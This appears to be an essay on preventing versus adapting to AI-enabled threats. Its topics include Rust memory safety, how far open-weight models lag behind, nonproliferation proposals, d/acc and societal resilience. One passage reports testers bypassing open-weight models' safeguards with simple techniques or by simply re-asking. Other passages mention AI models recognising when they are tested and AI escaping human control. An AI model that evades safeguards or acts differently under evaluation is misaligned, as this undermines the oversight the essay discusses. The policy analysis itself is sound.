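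Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. The team had found only one in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, and caught it before release. The comparison favors Rust because people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if the Rust code had ten more undiscovered flaws, its rate would still be about 450 times lower.

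The switch to Rust also seems to have saved work. The team had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of that size, and spent 25% less time reviewing Rust code. Preventing this group of flaws may therefore have become less work than coping with them.

Even so, the protection has gaps. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the language normally forbids. Bae (2026) reports in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* that Microsoft researchers used AI agents to find memory-safety bugs in Rust's standard libraries, including some that ordinary "safe" code could trigger. The one flaw in Android's Rust code turned out to be harmless on devices with Android's standard memory manager. The manager leaves guarded gaps between blocks of memory, an older coping measure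 that contained the flaw Rust had not prevented.

Fewer flaws also make the coping measures more effective. An attacker often has to combine several flaws to get past multiple layers of defence. Suppose an attack needs three flaws, and the attacker has an independent 80% chance of finding each. The attack is then possible about 51% of the time. If the chance of finding each flaw falls to 20%, the attack is possible less than 1% of the time.

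The Jericho Forum's founders could not have made this switch in 2004. Java was available, but it gave programmers too little control for the core of an operating system, and Rust had no stable release until 2015. The switch became feasible because some people kept working on prevention, as happened with solar power. The protection is still partial. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws of any kind in only 32% of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 cases, and Rust does not stop other methods, such as tricking a help desk into resetting someone else's password.

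### Secure by design

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took up the wider argument in 2023 under the name "secure by design". It asked makers to remove whole classes of flaw before selling a product, to turn on protections such as two-step login by default, and to stop charging extra for security logs. Google quotes a passage saying that only this approach would end the "vicious cycle of constantly creating and applying fixes".

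Jen Easterly and Eric Goldstein, then senior officials at CISA, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that technology companies had been passing the burden of security to the people least able to bear it. If everyone accepts that breaches are inevitable, a company whose product has an avoidable flaw can blame the resulting breach on the customer's failure to prepare. Suppose avoiding a flaw would cost the company $1 million, and the flaw costs 10,000 customers $1,000 each. Avoiding it would save $9 million overall, but a company that pays none of the customers' losses has little financial reason to do so. Software licences usually disclaim most liability for such losses.

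The argument is strongest for flaws that makers know how to prevent, and weaker for stolen passwords or for customers who leave a patch uninstalled for a year. Makers also can't foresee every kind of attack, and strict liability could drive away the volunteers who write much of the world's free software. "Assume breach" doesn't require anyone to excuse bad products, since a hospital can plan for intruders and still refuse to buy software with avoidable flaws. In practice, though, few hospitals can inspect the software they buy or do without it.

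Governments have begun to move some of the responsibility back to makers. In 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary pledge that CISA drafted, with goals such as reducing whole classes of flaw within a year. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which is compulsory, has required makers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since September 2026. From December 2027, makers must also meet basic security requirements before they can sell a digital product there.

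## Can the spread of dangerous AI capabilities still be prevented?

Work on solar panels and memory-safe programming languages made prevention cheaper over time. But dangerous AI capabilities get cheaper to obtain, which is the main reason to doubt that anyone can confine them to a few laboratories for long.

### Why a capability gets cheaper

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI may soon make it much easier for terrorists to attack power grids or release new diseases. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to keep models with these capabilities from terrorists indefinitely would damage freedom and still fail. Training the best model costs more each year, but once a developer has reached some level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, because researchers find methods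 that need less computing, chips improve, and developers can train new models on the answers of old ones.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reach for the first time, and the cost then falls by two-thirds every year. The cost will be about $11 million after two years, $1.2 million after four and $140,000 after six. Over those six years, the number of organisations that can afford a model with this capability will grow from a few to a great many.

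Models also get cheaper to run. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the prices of pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. These are advertised prices, so part of the difference may be profit.

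The largest open-weight models are too big for a home computer, but the research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). Frontier models remain expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced tests has only been possible with more expensive models.

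Toner therefore distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A rule with a frontier target applies to the most advanced systems at any given time, whatever they can do. Few companies can afford to build such systems, so a regulator can count those companies. A rule with a fixed-capability target applies to every system that can do a particular thing, such as help a novice hack the power grid. More people can build or run such a system every year. Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, not the most advanced one.

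She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

The analogy works best if the dangerous level of capability is fixed. In computer security, that level rises somewhat as defenders repair flaws. A model that could break into many systems in 2026 may be able to break into far fewer systems running 2028 software, but defenders need time to make those repairs.

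### How far behind are open-weight models?

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. A rough measure of this buffer is how long open-weight models take to match the first model with the capability, since nobody can control access to a model after its weights are public.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

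The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Tests soon become too easy, so old and new models rarely take the same ones. The index therefore uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. In its simplest form, the chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is two points higher. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a framework for linking tests in this way.

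The figure of 93 days depends on when the lag is measured. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days, and it grew by a day each day after that. For anyone preparing defences, 64 days is the more useful figure, because closed models had offered this level of ability for that long before people could download a model that matched it. Laboratories may have reached that level earlier with models they kept private.

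Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag in cybersecurity in October 2026, using Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best closed models had by then reached 171.

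AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, a few months earlier. CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembled, and the lags in the table come from their release dates.

| Measured by | Date (2026) | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months (2 at release) |
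| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months at release |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months at release |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity, narrow tasks | 4 months at release |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months at release |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking than in other things, so the pattern in the first two rows doesn't hold for every open-weight model. Part of the difference is timing. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, when its lag was about five months. Barry measured it six weeks later, before Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

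Models from different developers also have different strengths. The US and UK institutes tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on 41 tasks that involve exploiting security flaws. It never managed the most severe kind of attack, while the best closed models managed it 20 times on average with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter.

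The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Results can differ even between indexes from the same company, Artificial Analysis. Kimi only equalled Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index but scored higher on another index, cited in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of Epoch AI's cybersecurity scores are based on only a few tests.

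These measurements therefore support only a rough estimate of the lag at release, about two to seven months, and the private tests suggest it could be longer. There is also no clear trend. AISI found that the cybersecurity lag narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while Epoch AI's average for general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

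### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat dangerous AI much as they treat the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think that the threat of retaliation can restrain a rival state, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do.

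Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, and inspectors would check that the recipient still had the chips. Chips could also estimate their location from signal delays and switch themselves off in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on chips because chips are physical objects and because computing power largely determines how capable a model is, citing a correlation of over 95% between the two. But this correlation doesn't mean that a given capability will always need the same amount of computing, and the falling cost of replication suggests that it won't.

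For Hendrycks and colleagues, information security means protecting unpublished weights from well-resourced terrorists and from employees who might leak them out of conviction. They do not try to keep out the most capable states, because doing so could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about weights being published, and propose an international agreement not to release the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist.

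The third part is safeguards on the models that companies do offer to the public. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and filter their inputs and outputs. They would also check customers' identities, so that a virologist with a real need could still get help. Governments would test the safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues would hold developers partly responsible if somebody used their model to do great harm, rather than require them to have licenses.

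Toner criticises the three for wanting to prevent proliferation indefinitely. This criticism is harsher than their text justifies, since they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Toner herself supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability. The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, and differ mainly over how much control is justified to gain a delay.

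### Would the controls have to keep growing?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who study AI policy, argue against such controls in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026). They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, but most of their argument also applies to Hendrycks and colleagues.

They argue that nuclear controls were costly but partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, the main techniques are widely known, and rivals can match the most advanced models within months. A government determined to stop a capability from spreading would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and then decide which models and research anyone may publish. The next powerful digital technology would lead to demands for the same powers.

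Their main precedent is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a permanent backdoor into private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Protesters printed the code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

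This is good evidence that officials can overestimate a danger, underestimate a benefit and fail to contain software that many people already understand. It is weaker evidence about AI models that can carry out attacks. Encryption helps criminals hide, but it doesn't write their break-in tools. AI models also pose a different practical problem. An encryption algorithm fits on a T-shirt, whereas the weights of the largest open models fill about a terabyte, and somebody has to fund an expensive training run before anyone can copy them. Until the weights are public, a government has only a few developers to deal with. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention an opposing precedent, in which the country accepted more surveillance by the FBI after terrorists began to use dynamite.

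They ask supporters of such restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop. Hendrycks and colleagues partly do so, since they would forbid publication only above a certain threshold and would not license developers. But the threshold is a fixed level of capability, which more developers can reach over time. If ten companies can build an AI with an expert virologist's skills one year and 200 can three years later, inspectors have to watch 20 times as many companies. The objection is therefore strong against a permanent ban but much weaker against one that lasts only a year or two, while few developers can break it.

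### What can each measure delay, and for whom?

Chip controls mainly delay companies and states that want to train frontier models. Toner calls them useless for stopping somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. The controls do little against terrorists or criminals, who can download a finished model and rent computers to run it. By most of these measures, American export controls have not kept Chinese developers more than a few months behind, although nobody can observe how close they would have come without the controls. A chip shortage is not the only cause of the lag, since Amazon faced no export controls and its open-weight model was further behind than Moonshot's.

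We can measure the delay from staged release more directly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyber attacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. By late September, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. They put the delay at five months. In October, Epoch AI still scored GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview (160 against 165), so by that measure the delay lasted more than six months.

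Z.ai also showed some restraint, saying it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, as Axios reported in August 2026. The extra time seems to have achieved little. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of other open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers usually just had to ask again. Better safeguards would not last long, since users can often remove them.

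Securing a model's weights protects the delay a company gains by holding the model back. If thieves had copied Mythos Preview in April, they would have had its abilities about five months before anyone could download something comparable. Security delays criminal gangs more than states, because measures that stop a gang may not stop a major intelligence service. However good the security is, the delay ends when another developer publishes an equivalent model.

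So far dangerous capabilities have spread mostly because developers chose to publish them, and any delay lasts only until the least cautious capable developer publishes. Suppose five companies can build a given model, and each independently has an 80% chance of withholding its weights for a year. The chance that all five withhold them is 0.8^5, or about 33%, and with ten companies it falls to about 11%. As in Simpson's model of invasive species, an agreement that leaves out one capable developer may achieve very little.

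Prevention may work better for a narrow ability such as designing viruses than for hacking. Z.ai set out to build a better coding agent and also got a model that was very good at finding security flaws. Any developer who wants to sell a model that programs well may end up with one that hacks well, but few customers need expert virology, so a developer gives up much less by leaving it out. However, the table has no lags for biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields.

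A delay of a few months could help defenders, though some people doubt that it matters. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, had already concluded in June that nobody could confine these abilities to well-meaning users. That was probably right in the long run, but in June defenders still had about two months before GLM-5.3's weights were released.

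The AI researcher Nathan Lambert went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from April, since little seemed to change in the first month after GLM-5.3's release. After a wave of serious software flaws in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it. The lack of visible harm in September is weak evidence for his claim, because defenders had already had five months to fix flaws that would still have been open in April.

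Toner also suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities before they arrive. AI companies already run trials to see whether their models help people make biological weapons. A year's warning gives defenders as much time to prepare as a year's delay, without restricting publication. However, people are less likely to pay for defences against something that does not exist yet.

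### The frontier is a different problem

A government that cannot keep an old capability from spreading might still be able to slow the development of new ones. Training a frontier model requires a very large number of advanced chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. Toner says her argument does not apply at the frontier. She doubts that features built into chips would stop terrorists, but such features might help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement. She is also less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

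Slowing frontier AI development would also postpone misuse, because nobody can leak or publish a capability that doesn't exist yet. Rivalry or the difficulty of checking on each other may still keep governments from agreeing to a slowdown, but the falling cost of last year's capabilities would not.

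## What do defensive acceleration and societal resilience propose?

Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months helps only if people prepare in the meantime. Four proposals describe how they might do so. The proposals share many measures but differ on whether governments should also restrict AI models and whether defences would work against an AI system that escapes human control.

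### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration (d/acc) in late 2023. In *d/acc* (2025) he describes it as building technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, without handing more power to central authorities. It descends from differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in the early 2000s. Bostrom wanted to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that protection would arrive first. Buterin at first said little about slowing anything down, and he added a preference for decentralised tools.

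He sorts the work into four fields. Physical defence includes solar panels and batteries that keep a town supplied when the grid fails. Biological defence includes cleaner indoor air and vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions. Cyber defence includes formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as its designers specified. Information defence includes Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts.

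To show how these tools might work together, he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that detect the virus. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out within two months. This is plausible, but it leaves little margin for error. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of infected people stay at home and infect nobody, the average falls to 0.6. Without the filters it would be 1.2, and the outbreak would keep growing. It would also keep growing with the filters if those who stay at home still infect half as many people as they otherwise would, because the average would then be 1.05.

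Buterin prefers decentralised tools because a central authority can make mistakes that affect everyone, or abuse its power. He points out that the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. He also thinks that where attack is easy, people tend to accept a protector who then stays in charge. The weakness of this approach is that people may not use the tools available to them. Hong Kong had plenty of vaccines in 2021, but most of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated when Omicron arrived.

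Decentralised tools are also hard to sell, so somebody has to pay for them as public goods. Buterin has promoted quadratic funding, in which a central fund tops up private donations. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it gets $100. This rewards broad support, but Buterin accepts the criticism that it can become a popularity contest in which obscure software that everyone depends on gets nothing.

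### Liability and a pause on computing

Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defences, and governments must also slow down the dangerous work. He responded in 2025 by proposing two measures to gain time.

His first choice is liability, or making someone pay for the damage an AI system does. He would start with users, because they decide how the AI is used. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that build AI systems or offer them as a service. He also suggests charging the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks for an attack, to give them a reason to secure it. That could be harsh on a rural hospital that bought a badly designed scanner. Liability would also do little to restrain armed forces, which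 he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe involving superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to impose a "soft pause", cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need weekly digital signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any body refused to sign, every such chip would stop. The bodies would have to authorise all the chips or none, so no government could secretly exempt its own army. The scheme would exclude laptops and other consumer devices.

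The soft pause depends on rival governments all agreeing to fit the switch and on no manufacturer leaving it out. Using the switch would also shut down AI tools that defenders and hospitals rely on. To address this problem, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends making society more resilient to the harm from an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure. This adaptation would make a drastic form of prevention easier to use, because officials would have less to fear from ordering a shutdown.

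Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The 2025 version of d/acc therefore uses prevention to gain time for defences, much as New Zealand's border closure gained time for vaccination.

### Does a tool help attackers or defenders more?

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more for the same investment. Defensive acceleration (d/acc) depends on people being able to predict this balance well enough to choose which technologies to speed up. The balance is easy to predict for an air filter, which can't be used to attack anyone, but much harder to predict for software that finds security flaws.

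A fuzzer, for example, feeds huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to a program to see what makes it crash. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such tools have long found flaws on a scale no person can match, and that anyone can download them. The tools nevertheless became mainly defensive, because software makers could use them too and had better access to their own code. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

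A simple model shows how a better tool can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Defenders and attackers have equally good tools, so each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. If defenders fix everything they find before attackers look, attackers find 100 × p(1 − p) usable flaws on average. That is 16 flaws when p is 20%, 25 when it is 50%, and 9 when it is 90%.

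The result depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws, and on whether customers install the fixes. If both sides' tools find exactly the same flaws, the fixes leave attackers with nothing to use. But against customers who never update, attackers with a 90% tool can use all 90 flaws they find, ten times as many as against everyone else. Giving defenders the tool first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in its Project Glasswing programme, therefore helps most when fixes reach customers quickly.

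The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI research meant to strengthen defences can also speed up attacks. It cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Software that helps a government analyse large amounts of data could also help it watch its citizens.

Defending against manipulation may be harder still. A developer can train an AI system to persuade people by measuring how often they change their minds. Training a system to protect people from manipulation is harder, because the developer would need to know when people were right to change their minds.

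### The resilience cycle

Bernardi and colleagues start from particular threats rather than particular technologies. They want society to identify and assess a risk, compare possible responses, carry out the best ones, measure whether they work, and use the results in the next assessment. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

For example, to prepare for terrorists using AI to attack a power grid, researchers could test whether new models have the necessary skills, and utilities could report attempted attacks. Officials would then compare measures such as faster repair of software flaws, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid. After choosing some, they might measure how long it takes to restore power in a drill, and change the plan if it takes too long.

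Bernardi and colleagues make nine recommendations, in three groups:

| Purpose | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Understand the risks | Measure and predict what AI can do; let outside experts scrutinise major decisions; set up systems for reporting incidents |
| Carry out defences | Release frontier models in stages; teach the public and decision-makers about AI; penalise known harmful uses |
| Set the strategy | Use AI for defence; cooperate internationally; fund adaptation |

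Staged release is prevention, but Bernardi and colleagues include it because it gives everyone else more time to adapt.

The proposal assumes that institutions can complete the cycle fast enough. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and harm is often harder to trace to an AI system. Officials, companies and the public have to agree on the problem, organisations need money and staff, and some measures require several countries to act together. If one cycle takes two years and a dangerous capability spreads within seven months, attackers have it for 17 months before the defences are ready.

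One remedy is to start building defenses before the threat arrives. For example, two American government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work on protecting infrastructure because they expected the spread of AI that finds software flaws.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner wants people to build defences during the adaptation buffer, the period before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. The buffer begins when a frontier model first shows the capability, or earlier if people can clearly forecast it. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

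For cybersecurity, she suggests a large programme to help operators of critical infrastructure change their practices, incentives to add the abilities of new frontier models to widely used defensive software, and plans for recovering from a major attack. For biology, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in either field and these are only sketches.

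Suppose a frontier model learns to attack hospital networks in month 0, and an equivalent open-weight model appears in month 7, a lag near the upper end of those seen recently in cybersecurity. Software makers need three months to repair the flaws it can exploit. Hospitals need nine months to train staff and set up separate backups, and eighteen to replace equipment that is too old to secure. The table shows how many months attackers have the model before each defence is finished.

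| Situation | Three-month defence | Nine-month defence | Eighteen-month defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work starts in month 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Officials take two months to agree on funding | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Work starts six months early, thanks to a forecast | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Developers delay the open-weight model by three months | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Both the forecast and the delay | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A month of warning helps as much as a month of delay here. Together, they would have to add 11 months for the old equipment to be replaced in time.

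In the table, each defence counts as useless until it is finished, which is too pessimistic for some of them. If the nine-month programme reaches hospitals at a steady rate, about 78% have their new backups by month 7. The other hospitals are still exposed, and attackers who can identify them may concentrate on them.

It is too optimistic because it considers only one threat. If a new dangerous capability appeared every six months and each needed 18 months of work, three programmes would always be competing for the same staff. Toner accepts that her strategy might fail if AI advanced this fast. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats, economic disruption and political turmoil all come within a few years.

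### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor make the broadest argument for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and worry more about what people will do with it than about superintelligence. They would reject multiplying a loss by its probability. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude.

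Instead, they look for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their view of AI turned out to be wrong. They think this is true of protecting democratic institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up early warning systems and protections for whistleblowers. They also favour promoting competition through open models, and having several regulators instead of one. They admit that these last two measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall the weights of open models that have already been released.

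They object to nonproliferation mainly because it creates single points of failure. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of services will depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit all those services. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relies on keeping models secret is also badly exposed if somebody leaks one. This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions alone, but a government that has built defences can still benefit from a restriction that works for a while.

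In the 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have invested so little in resilience, despite its usefulness, because it requires ordinary government to work well. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies have to act on what they learn. In the United States, this has become difficult because procedures and veto points have built up over decades. Restricting AI companies is easier, because the president can often do it alone. It also feels fairer, because it puts the burden on the companies that create the risk.

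This explanation is convincing, but it also counts against their proposal. If the American government is too weak to organise resilience, it may not get the defences built before dangerous capabilities spread. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments need to get better at normal policymaking anyway, because other technologies will pose similar problems. Bengio and colleagues add that the shortfall also has an economic cause, because the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single organisation has enough reason to pay for them.

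### Where the proposals disagree

| Proposal | Restrict models? | Who should act? | Does it cover loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | Liability first, then a temporary worldwide cut in computing | Mostly independent builders and users; international bodies for the pause | Yes |
| Bernardi and colleagues | Yes, alongside adaptation | Governments, AI companies, academics and non-profits | Yes, mainly a gradual loss |
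| Toner | Short delays to counter misuse | Governments at every level, companies and individuals | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Rarely | Many agencies and organisations, with no single regulator in charge | They doubt that superintelligence is the main danger |

People disagree over restrictions partly because they expect different things from future AI. Spreading good models widely gives more defenders access to them, which helps if the main danger is people misusing AI. But if the danger is an AI system that acts against everyone, each extra copy may be another potential attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this conflict and do not think a compromise can resolve it, because a measure that reduces one danger may increase the other.

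Buterin believes that d/acc would also help against a hostile AI. He reasons that to take over, it would have to hack our computers, create a plague or manipulate us, and that defences exist or could exist against each. This assumes that the list is complete and that human defenders can keep up with a more capable opponent.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest that regulators could counter the gradual handover of decisions to AI systems by limiting automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy. Regulators already restrict new drugs until trials show that they are safe. The comparison works only if a trial reveals how an AI system will behave later. That is less certain than it is for a drug, because AI models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes.

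### Programmes so far

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that efforts to build resilience to AI were uneven and largely untested. Many of the measures they list, such as offline backups and stockpiles of medicine, have a track record against older threats, but little research shows how well they work against threats that involve AI.

Governments have started with small programmes. The UK's AISI has a research team on societal resilience and has awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, from a total of up to £4 million. In the United States, DARPA pays for research on automatically translating old C code into Rust, which would extend the kind of prevention that worked for Android. DARPA also ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in critical software.

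The largest sums come from OpenAI and its nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience. In March 2026 it set out a $1 billion plan and put Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, in charge of resilience (Fortune, 2026). In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba calls resilience "the work of our generation". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it critical to include "a resilience-style approach" in how the world thinks about safety (Business Today, 2026).

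"Resilience" can include prevention. OpenAI's update on the foundation lists three areas for the resilience programme: AI's effects on children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. Independent testing and safer models are prevention, so the size of the programme's budget does not show how much money will go to adaptation.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a separate $1 billion commitment to help people who protect essential services. It includes training, technical support and subsidised access to OpenAI's own cybersecurity models. A hospital that first needs to hire someone to use the models would benefit less from a discount than from the same amount in cash. The commitment equals 0.2% of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners plan to spend over four years on Stargate, a project to build data centres.

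Researchers are giving adaptation more attention too. In July 2026, the *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made societal resilience one of its four main areas. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) explain that the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough. They made this change without dropping any area of prevention.

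### Can anyone measure readiness?

To know whether its defences will be ready, a government needs a way to measure them. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring three things for each country and each risk. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as how much a country relies on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond and recover straight after a shock, and adaptive capacity is the ability to reduce risks over the longer term. For cyber attacks, coping capacity might include how quickly organisations install patches and how many security professionals the country has.

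Much of this is hard to observe, so the framework uses indirect measures. Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating the supply of security professionals from the number of people who use GitHub, a code-sharing website. But a country can have many programmers and still have nobody to secure its rural hospitals.

They applied the framework to Australia using public data and found possible gaps in medical stockpiles and in the screening of orders for biological and chemical materials. They could not say whether Australia was adequately prepared, because nobody has defined what adequate preparation for AI would be. Many of their sources were international rankings, which show only whether one country is doing better than another.

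Rankings can also be badly wrong. Gandhi and colleagues found the Global Health Security Index useful for biological risks because it publishes its detailed scores. Its first edition, in October 2019, rated the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic. Both then had far more COVID-19 deaths per person than New Zealand, which the index had ranked well below them.

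In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) apply the same three categories to companies that supply AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. They ask, for instance, whether a company gives customers monitoring tools that show when an agent has failed. They tried this approach on Microsoft's public documents, which can show what the company offers but not whether a customer could stop a faulty agent in time.

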